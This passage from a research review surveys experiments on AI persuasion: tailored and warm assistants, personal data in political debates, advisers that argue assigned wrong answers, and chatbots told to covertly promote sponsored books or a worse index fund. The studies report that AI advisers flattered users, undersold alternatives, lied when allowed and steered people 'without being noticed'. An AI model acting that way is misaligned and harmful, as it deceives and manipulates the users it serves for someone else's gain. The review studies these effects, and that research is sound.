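*Personalized to Persuade*, by the researchers who ran *The Decision to Verify*, found almost the opposite result. Its 407 UK participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting aside money for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

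Participants then questioned an assistant, also based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers wrote its arguments in advance and used the same ones for everyone. They told it not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, but it did encourage participants to look at the budget again.

Half the participants got a tailored version, which began with a notice that it would base its explanations on their background, then used analogies and terms from their job, studies or hobbies. Half of all participants got a warm version, which praised their questions and added emojis. Like the stock experiment, this one varied the two factors separately, creating four groups of about 100.

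| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points out of 100) | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The plainest assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring and warmth each reduced this effect by seven or eight points when used alone. Combining them removed most of that reduction, and the assistant with both was not significantly less persuasive than the plain one. The estimates are rough. For example, tailoring a neutral assistant could have reduced its effect by anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

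Most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat, whichever version they used. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. This experiment also had no group without an assistant, but second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain why approvers switched so much more often than rejecters. We again can't tell whether those who switched made better decisions, because the researchers designed the scenario so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer.

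Neither tailoring nor warmth significantly changed trust in the assistant. People who said they knew more about AI had less trust in the assistant's honesty and lack of bias, but they relied on it more, in that they were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it.

The researchers suggest several reasons why tailoring backfired, none of which they tested. Tailoring made each answer about 21 words longer, and the extra words were not about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. But tailoring lengthened the warm assistant's answers just as much without making that assistant less persuasive. References to someone's hobbies may also seem odd from an assistant with a flat tone, though natural from a friendly one. Finally, tailoring and praise may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to win them over.

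### Personal data in political arguments

The best-known claims about personalised AI come from research on political persuasion. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each person a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. They also gave some opponents the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

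GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had personal data about the person it was debating. The odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such data. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The data didn't detectably help human opponents, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use it.

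The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to people who lacked it, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 has anyway. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The original article reported that this difference was significant, but the researchers later found a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected difference as 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The researchers advise caution in crediting the result to personalisation alone. The data may well have helped GPT-4, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

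Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied far more people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade them of a particular position, and the researchers then compared their views with those of people who had no such conversation, using a scale from 0 to 100.

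The experiments tested three methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the user's initial opinion and written reasons for it. The second trained the model on past conversations that included this information along with nine facts about the user, such as age and political party. The third used the same information to choose the most promising of a dozen or more candidate replies. None added more than one point.

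| Change to the assistant | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimated) | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a second model that predicts how persuasive they will be (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

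For comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people's views by 8.3 points. Personalisation had an effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), but all the other changes in the table had larger ones. The strongest methods worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims, and they tended to make it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

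### Why the results differ

These four experiments differed in the kind of tailoring, the participants' prior opinions, and the outcomes they measured. The last column of the table compares each tailored AI with the same AI without the tailoring.

| Experiment | What the AI used | Opinion beforehand | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Life circumstances and values | A ranking made minutes earlier | 59.2% changed their ranking, against 35.0% |
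| *Personalized to Persuade* | Analogies from a job, course or hobby | None before the experiment | No clear effect on average, and a loss of 7 to 8 points when the assistant was neutral |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Views on US political issues | Odds 48.7% higher, but possibly no effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with personal facts | Views on UK political issues | 0.43 points more persuasion |

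The choice of comparison group explains most of the apparent conflict between the two political studies. If the human debaters are left out, the debate experiment's results are compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or almost none. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of the size Hackenburg and colleagues found. Other things being equal, an experiment with 900 people has a margin of error about nine times as wide as one with 77,000.

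Tailoring may have helped with stocks but not with the flood barrier because the AI used the personal information differently. Telling a woman near retirement that a steady company suits her gives her a reason to choose it. Comparing a flood barrier to brakes may help a keen cyclist understand the barrier, but it gives him no reason to reject the budget. The stock experiment can't confirm this, because its tailoring combined values, income, age and frequent references to the participant's own life, any of which could have made the difference.

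Evidence from politics also suggests that appealing to people's values does not always make an argument more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed some models to use moral reframing, presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. These models were less persuasive than those instructed only to be as persuasive as they could. Values may matter more in personal decisions than in arguments about public policy, because a user's values help determine which option is best for them.

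The two studies also defined untailored advice differently. In the stock experiment, even the untailored assistant knew each person's first ranking and the reasons for it. In the political study, giving a model that kind of information counted as the simplest form of personalisation. The stock experiment therefore measured the effect of adding further personal facts. But two of the methods in the political study also included personal facts and still gained less than a point, so this difference can't explain the whole gap.

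Tailoring might work best on people whose opinions are weak. In the debates, GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat human opponents on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not where they held strong ones. The estimate for strong opinions was still 64.2%, though, and differed mainly in its wider margin of error. A ranking of unfamiliar stocks made a few minutes earlier is presumably easy to shift, which would fit the large effect in that experiment. But a weak prior opinion can't be enough by itself, because tailoring didn't help with the flood barrier, about which people had no earlier opinion at all.

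The measured effect of personalisation depends on the outcome. Rahman and colleagues found a large effect on stock rankings but none on how likely people said they were to invest. Interest in the AI's top stock rose by only 1.5 points more with context-based personalisation than without it, which could easily be chance. In the flood experiment, tailoring reduced persuasion by 1.7 points when averaged over the warm and neutral versions, also within the range of chance. The political study found a gain of 0.43 points. These three results come from scales that measure different things, but all the scales run from 0 to 100, and tailoring made little difference on average on any of them.

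It is unclear why tailoring changed people's rankings but not their ratings. Two nearly tied stocks can swap places after a tiny change in someone's opinion, but this should happen about as often without tailoring if the ratings shift by the same amount. Tailored arguments may have made people readier to act on opinions that the chat would have given them anyway. That would matter in practice, because an investor eventually has to choose which stock to buy. However, participants in the flood experiment also had to make a definite choice, and tailoring didn't change it. Nobody in either experiment had money at stake, so the finding that personal facts change decisions rests mainly on one hypothetical ranking of three stocks.

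## Experiments on whether users' reliance follows the assistant's accuracy

The stock rankings in the previous section had no known correct answer. With questions that do, researchers can test whether people learn through conversation to follow an assistant that is always right and ignore one that is always wrong.

### Five conversations with one adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether users' reliance follows the assistant's accuracy. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The researchers chose questions that people find tricky, and students got only about half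 of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, a mixed adviser did so half the time, and an unhelpful adviser never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched answers. As feedback, some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

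The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in every experiment except the last, which used GPT-5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

| Experiment | People | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Switched: helpful | Switched: mixed | Switched: unhelpful |
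|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Unsure, right or wrong | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | Unsure, right or wrong | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | Confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 US adults | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

With feedback, people followed the helpful adviser much more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the track record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the unhelpful adviser had been wrong all four times, but it still persuaded 48% of its users to give up a correct answer they had been very sure of. The helpful adviser persuaded 38%, though the difference could be chance.

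In the third experiment, the adviser's last claim was always false. Feedback reduced the share of people misled by the unhelpful adviser from 48% to 21%, but raised the share misled by the helpful one from 38% to 67%. People had learned how often the adviser was right, but not how to notice its errors. Knowing how often it is right is still useful if the adviser is right almost every time. Ben, from the first section, could learn from this kind of feedback how much advice to accept, but not how to spot errors as Ana does.

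In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the AI more as it built up a good record. They conclude that trust in these systems is "lost rather than gained". This may be a little too strong, since feedback on a good record increased reliance in the third experiment. In an exploratory comparison in the fourth, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%, although the rise was no longer clearly significant when the researchers used a different baseline.

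An adviser's bad record also had a limited effect. When people were unsure of their own answer, the unhelpful adviser still persuaded 61% of them after they had seen its four mistakes corrected. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

### Why people learned so little without feedback

Without feedback, a user has to judge the adviser by what she already believes. Suppose she is right on a share *c* of the questions she feels sure about, and the adviser is right on a share *a*. If their errors are unrelated, then on two-option questions they agree with probability

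$$P(\text{agree}) = ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

On questions with two possible answers, a user who is right 90% of the time will find that a perfect adviser agrees with her on 90% of them and one that is always wrong agrees on 10%, so she should soon notice the difference. But if she is right only half the time, every adviser will agree with her on about half the questions, and she can't use agreement to judge how accurate an adviser is.

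Jones and colleagues deliberately put their participants in the second situation. Each participant was right about two of the first four questions and wrong about the other two, and every adviser agreed with them twice. People who ask an assistant about something they partly understand have more knowledge to judge its answers with, so they might do better without feedback than these participants did. However, people's confidence in what they know can be misplaced. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they were at least 90% sure of, though the questions were chosen to be tricky.

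In earlier studies of human advisers, which Jones and colleagues cite, people did learn without feedback which advisers were reliable. Some of those studies used questions with numerical answers, such as the year of a historical event. These answers can reveal an adviser's ignorance in a way that a choice between two options doesn't. For example, an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know the answer. An AI can also make a wrong answer harder to spot by giving a plausible explanation for it.

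Participants noticed some of the falsehoods. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, even without feedback, the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. But people who had resisted a false claim were no less willing to follow the AI at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

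Participants' ratings of the adviser changed more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, 61% of people with feedback followed the unhelpful adviser's advice, but when asked shortly afterwards whether they would follow its advice in a real situation, the group gave it 2.5 out of 7. In the second, people without feedback correctly judged that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, yet followed both equally.

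Participants also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. Someone had instructed it to mislead them, but they rated that explanation (5.9 out of 7) about as likely as honest mistakes (5.7).

### Conversations, one-line hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line message stating which answer was correct, with no explanation or chance to reply. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, while conversations persuaded 42%. When participants got feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too, and 25% followed helpful hints while 6% followed unhelpful ones. On the researchers' main measure, the benefit of a good record was not significantly larger in conversations than with hints. Conversation therefore made the adviser more persuasive without clearly making people better at learning which adviser to follow.

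Conversation helped people judge individual claims. In the early rounds without feedback, false hints persuaded people at least as often as true ones (32% versus 25%), whereas in conversation true answers had the large advantage described above. Talking may expose the weak points of a false argument.

This advantage for true claims depended on how sure people were of their first answer. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which a claim's truth was independent of the AI's record, and estimate that true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure, but only about one point with people who were 50% sure. People usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, which is when true claims had the smallest advantage. The true answer was also the one the AI would normally have given, and the AI may simply argue better for such answers.

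In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from other participants instead of the AI. Across all conversations, participants agreed with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Being right in all the earlier conversations, rather than half of them, raised the AI's success rate in the fifth from 55% to 90%, but raised human advisers' success rate only from 45% to 51%.

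These human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and in about half the conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they had the correct answer to defend, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A physics teacher would probably have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer an AI's arguments to an expert's.

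Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion. When the AI flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that it persuaded them were about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for how the participant opened the conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the success. Flattery also can't explain most of the AI's influence, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive although it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

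The first three experiments used students at one US university, and none of the four paid people for correct answers. The advisers were also told to argue for an assigned answer, whereas an ordinary assistant mostly makes mistakes by accident and may express doubt or back down when a user objects. Even with these instructions, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day would be half its day-10 size, and GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9. The percentages in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary assistants mislead people.

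### "Cognitive surrender"

Jones and colleagues' participants had to talk to the adviser, whereas Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people choose whether to consult one. They gave them seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

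The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, about two thirds of whom could use a chatbot (GPT-4o) on each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation. People opened the chat on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

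| Situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, correct on this problem | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, wrong on this problem | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), even though it was wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which means using a tool as part of one's own reasoning. But the experiment recorded people's answers, not how carefully they had thought, so someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

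Like the agreement fraction, the 79.8% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm, although it includes problems on which people never opened the chat.

Following the chatbot so readily could still pay off. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of problems and people use it in the same way whatever its accuracy, they will get

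$$71.0\,a + 31.5\,(1-a)$$

per cent of the problems right. This exceeds 45.8 once *a* is above 0.36, so even a chatbot that was wrong slightly more often than right would have improved people's scores. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The danger is greater where the user would have done well alone or where a single error is costly.

In a later online experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave half the participants a small payment and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each problem whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct advice from faulty advice.

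Feedback worked differently here than in Jones and colleagues' experiments because the chatbot's errors were random, so people couldn't use its record to predict whether the next answer would be right. They could learn only that it made mistakes, which gave them a reason to check each answer. The money gave them another reason, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Even with both feedback and money, people followed faulty advice more than half the time.

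In both sets of experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to mislead. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability got more questions right at first, but were no better at resisting the adviser.

An AI's answer may also stop people from recognising that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this with six questions about minor film details, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Small rewards and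 penalties made people more cautious but didn't remove the effect. A user who knows she is unsure might look for a second source, so losing that doubt could also make her less likely to discover that the assistant is wrong.

### Preferring an adviser and following its advice

People can trust one adviser more than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

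People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations), and as more rational and convincing. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

The two kinds of adviser recommended much the same thing, so this result doesn't show that trust has no effect on behaviour. Among advisers who suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans. The AI also affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisers. When the researchers gave the AI the decision without a user, it gave the full £97 in all 20 attempts. With a user, it seems to have adapted to the user's plans, so following its advice would often have meant doing roughly what the user already intended. The result is also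 imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI advice, compared with no advice, runs from about £10 less to £1 more.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advice had less effect. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), the better provider was always cheaper overall, and participants earned more for better decisions. They therefore had both the means and a reason to check the advice, but many still followed the chatbot's advice to choose the worse fund.

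In 2026 experiments by researchers at City St George's, University of London, most participants preferred human advice, but advice from an AI influenced them just as much. More than 1,250 people said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI, then made investment decisions with real money at stake. They received recommendations from one or the other, assigned at random, and could revise their decisions. The Ukrainian news outlet Ракурс describes the experiments in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people").

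The researchers compare this to learning styles, since someone may prefer watching videos but learn more from text. Preference may still affect whom people choose to consult, a choice that random assignment removes. But the researchers note that people in the UK and the US increasingly ask AI for advice even as their attitudes towards it worsen. Disliking AI may therefore offer little protection against its mistakes. The gap between attitudes and use is widest among young people, who dislike AI more than older people do but use it more.

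### When users get feedback in ordinary life

Jones and colleagues showed some participants the correct answer immediately and gave others no feedback. They point out that real feedback may come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come.

| What the user asks for | What she finds out | What it tells her about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A museum's opening hours | Whether the door is open that day | Whether this answer was right |
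| A spreadsheet formula | An error message, or a plausible total | A lot if the formula fails, little if the total is wrong but looks right |
| A covering letter | A rejection weeks later, with no reason given | Very little, since others may have been better qualified |
| A pension fund | Its returns over decades | Little, and too late to help |
| Whether she was unfair to her sister | Perhaps nothing | Perhaps nothing |

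A user may therefore form her view of an assistant on the easy cases and apply it to the others. If it is always right about museums and formulas, she may also follow its pension advice, although its accuracy there could be quite different. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues makes this a reasonable worry, because people who had seen the adviser proved right were the most likely to accept its final false claim. But the experiment mixed several subjects and didn't test whether people who come to trust an adviser on one subject also trust it on another.

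Even with perfect feedback, users need time to notice that an assistant is only sometimes wrong. An assistant that is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting four answers in a row right. It is much easier to tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong. Users also mostly get feedback on advice they followed, so a traveller who ignores a suggestion to spend a weekend in Seville never finds out how good it would have been.

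What a user learns about an assistant can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model. Jones and colleagues, for example, had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model.

Users can get feedback by checking answers elsewhere, but Yazan and colleagues found in their trivia experiment that many don't. For some decisions, such as whether a sudden headache needs emergency care, checking beforehand is much safer than waiting for the outcome. It is still unclear how authoritative a check must be to reduce reliance. Jones and colleagues used the experiment itself as the authority on what was correct, leaving open whether a doubtful friend or a conflicting website would reduce people's reliance as much.

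## Experiments with assistants that promote someone else's interest

The AI advisers in the previous section argued for answers that researchers had assigned, and nobody profited when a participant believed them. But a shop or bank that runs an assistant profits from some of its users' choices, so it may want the assistant to steer people, or move them toward an option because it serves the operator rather than because it suits them. "Theory and simulation" showed how training for sales could produce such an assistant. In experiments with people, researchers usually skip this training and write the goal into the assistant's hidden instructions.

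### A choice between two novels

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with 528 people in the UK. Participants had ten minutes to ask a shopping assistant, based on GPT-4, about two Haruki Murakami novels with similar prices and ratings. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one of them by stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, without lying. Participants then said which book they would buy, but they didn't buy it.

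One participant liked fantasy and crime. The assistant admitted that *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky, was the closer match. But it had to promote *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, so it praised the participant's "adventurous spirit" and suggested trying something different.

The share of people choosing a novel was 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted that novel than when it promoted the other one. Because this compares assistants promoting opposite choices, the effect relative to a neutral assistant would be smaller, perhaps about half, but the experiment had no neutral version to check this.

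### Sponsored e-books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used an assistant based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

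Each catalogue search gave the assistant the five titles that best matched its query, and the software randomly made one of them "sponsored". A fifth of the search engine's results were also sponsored. People whose choices were unaffected by sponsorship would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
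| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most of the 39-point difference between the search engine and the persuasive assistant came from the instruction to persuade, not the chat format. The format could have mattered too, since people might look at fewer books in a chat or take the first one more seriously. But the second version in the table, which had the same interface and models as the persuasive one and also showed sponsored books first, described them neutrally and raised the share of people who chose one by only 4.4 points over the search engine, which could be chance. Instructing the assistant to persuade added another 34.4 points. If 26.8% of people would have chosen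 a sponsored book anyway, the instruction changed the choice of nearly half of the others. The five models did not differ significantly.

The experiment did not include an honest assistant that argued just as hard for the book that suited the user best. Such an assistant might also have won over 60% of people. The 34.4 points therefore measure how readily people follow an assistant that argues for something, which here was chosen at random.

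The persuasive assistants described sponsored books in glowing terms and linked them to the user's tastes, as the tailored assistant did with stocks in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. They also undersold the other books, adding caveats and warnings to them far more often than to sponsored ones (a difference of 55 percentage points) and more often giving them only a flat, brief description (42 points). They rarely made outright false claims about sponsored books. Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the assistant undersold the alternatives. The researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so some users may have both invited more caveats and been easier to persuade.

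### What the books were worth to the people who chose them

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had really convinced people, because those who had merely given in to it would have been more likely to take the money.

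This test can't show whether people got the book they would have liked best. Suppose one book is worth $5 to a reader and the sponsored one is worth $2. She would keep either one over $1, so the test would miss her $3 loss. It also measures what she thinks of the book after hearing the assistant praise it, before she has read any of it. People who used the chat versions were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search engine, but no more confident that their book was a good fit.

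The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive assistant and by 3.2 points with the neutral chat. It fell by 1.2 points with the search engine, which could be chance. Only about a third of people had kept the book at first, so a 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of them gave it up once they knew, though Salvi and colleagues call these drops modest.

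Even so, the steering probably did little harm. Each sponsored title was one of the five best matches for a query, so it was often a reasonable choice. Participants also didn't care much about the books, since about two thirds preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average. A reader who couldn't tell the five titles apart lost nothing by taking the sponsored one. A real sponsor could do more damage by promoting something overpriced or unsuitable.

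### Two index funds, one always better

Greubel and colleagues designed their experiment with two virtual index funds (described in the previous section) so that they could say for certain when a participant chose badly, which nobody can do when the choice is between books.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, worth 25 pence per 100 units. She first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, from 15 units to all 100, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Only then did she see the fees of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the total at the end. Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% at the end. If she invests *x* units per period, she ends up with

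$$\text{final value} = (x - \text{purchase fee}) \times (1 - \text{final fee}) \times G$$

*G* is the growth of the index, which is the same for both funds, so one fund leaves her with more money whatever the market does, and her attitude to risk makes no difference. If she invests 45 units, A is better (43 × 0.91 = 39.1, compared with 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 for B). If she invests all 100, B is better (94 × 0.97 = 91.2, compared with 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for A). B becomes the better fund above about 67 units.

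Because the amount was fixed first, the adviser could influence only the choice of fund, and the researchers knew which fund was better for each investor. The two fees look like a trade-off, so the task was hard enough for advice to be useful. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund.

The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, had access to the fees and the amount invested. Its hidden instructions were to subtly steer the investor toward one randomly chosen fund, using no more than three short sentences per message. When the researchers asked the same model which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases. It could therefore have worked out the right answer even when it was promoting the worse fund.

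| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Another participant | 48.8% | 80.1% |
| Professional financial adviser | 38.4% | 82.2% |

These large effects came from conversations in which investors most often sent just one message. The comparison within each row is the most reliable, because the researchers chose the promoted fund at random. Comparisons between kinds of adviser are less reliable, because the researchers tested them on different days with groups that differed somewhat in age and occupation, although adjusting for these differences changed the main results very little.

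The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, but lay advisers still had much less influence than the chatbot. Professional advisers came closer, but only 200 investors talked to one, so it is unclear how far they fell short. The chatbot's advantage had little to do with the number of messages or the kinds of argument it used. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbot's side of the conversations as more persuasive than the humans'. This might only reflect a bias toward its own writing, but a Claude model gave similar ratings.

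Greubel and colleagues also looked at people who had invested at least 67 units, for whom B was better. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose correctly, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. The researchers take this as a sign that even people who make good decisions alone are vulnerable. However, 71.9% of the people for whom A was better also chose B when they had no advice. The researchers acknowledge that many people probably just picked the lower percentage fee. If so, some of the investors who chose well alone were lucky, and it is less surprising that a chatbot could change a decision they hadn't fully worked out.

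Choosing the wrong fund also cost little. Someone who invested all 100 units would lose about 6 pence on average, and nobody could expect to lose more than about 9 pence. The experiment clearly shows that the chatbot made decisions worse, but participants had little reason to check its advice. With real savings, small differences in fees can add up to large sums over 30 years.

### Labels and disclosed interests

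In the cheap-talk model from "Theory and simulation", knowing the adviser's interest protects the listener. Sponsorship labels and disclosures give people this kind of knowledge, but they have had little effect in these experiments.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning than without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels and warning may have had some effect. Even a 12-point fall would leave most of the 34-point effect of persuasion. The labels didn't stop the assistant from arguing for the sponsored books, and it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

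In the fund experiment, people who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make them more sceptical, but the chatbot had about as much influence as the neutral one. The disclosure didn't reveal which fund earned the bonus, so investors would have had to guess for themselves that the chatbot would recommend that fund. The experiment could also have missed a benefit of up to about 9 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

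A user who knows that a product is sponsored still has to judge what the assistant says about it, which is harder. If the assistant says that a thriller is perfect for someone who loved the last one she read, she can't learn from a "Sponsored" label whether this is true or what the assistant left out about the other four books. A clearer disclosure might say that the assistant is instructed to promote this book over others that match her request equally well. None of these experiments tested such a message during the conversation. Salvi and colleagues came closest by giving an explanation afterwards, which led people in the labelled group to give up their books about as often as people who had seen no labels.

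Operators may also have a reason not to label adverts. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot whose answers contained no adverts, labelled adverts or unlabelled ones. Participants struggled to notice the adverts and rated the answers with unlabelled adverts more highly. Once they learned about the adverts, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

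### Who notices

After the task in the e-book experiment, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the openly persuasive assistant, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but on average 80% of the books those participants named were sponsored.

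The 35.1% score for the labelled version probably understates what people knew, because someone who saw the labels but thought the assistant's advice was fair would truthfully say she had noticed no bias.

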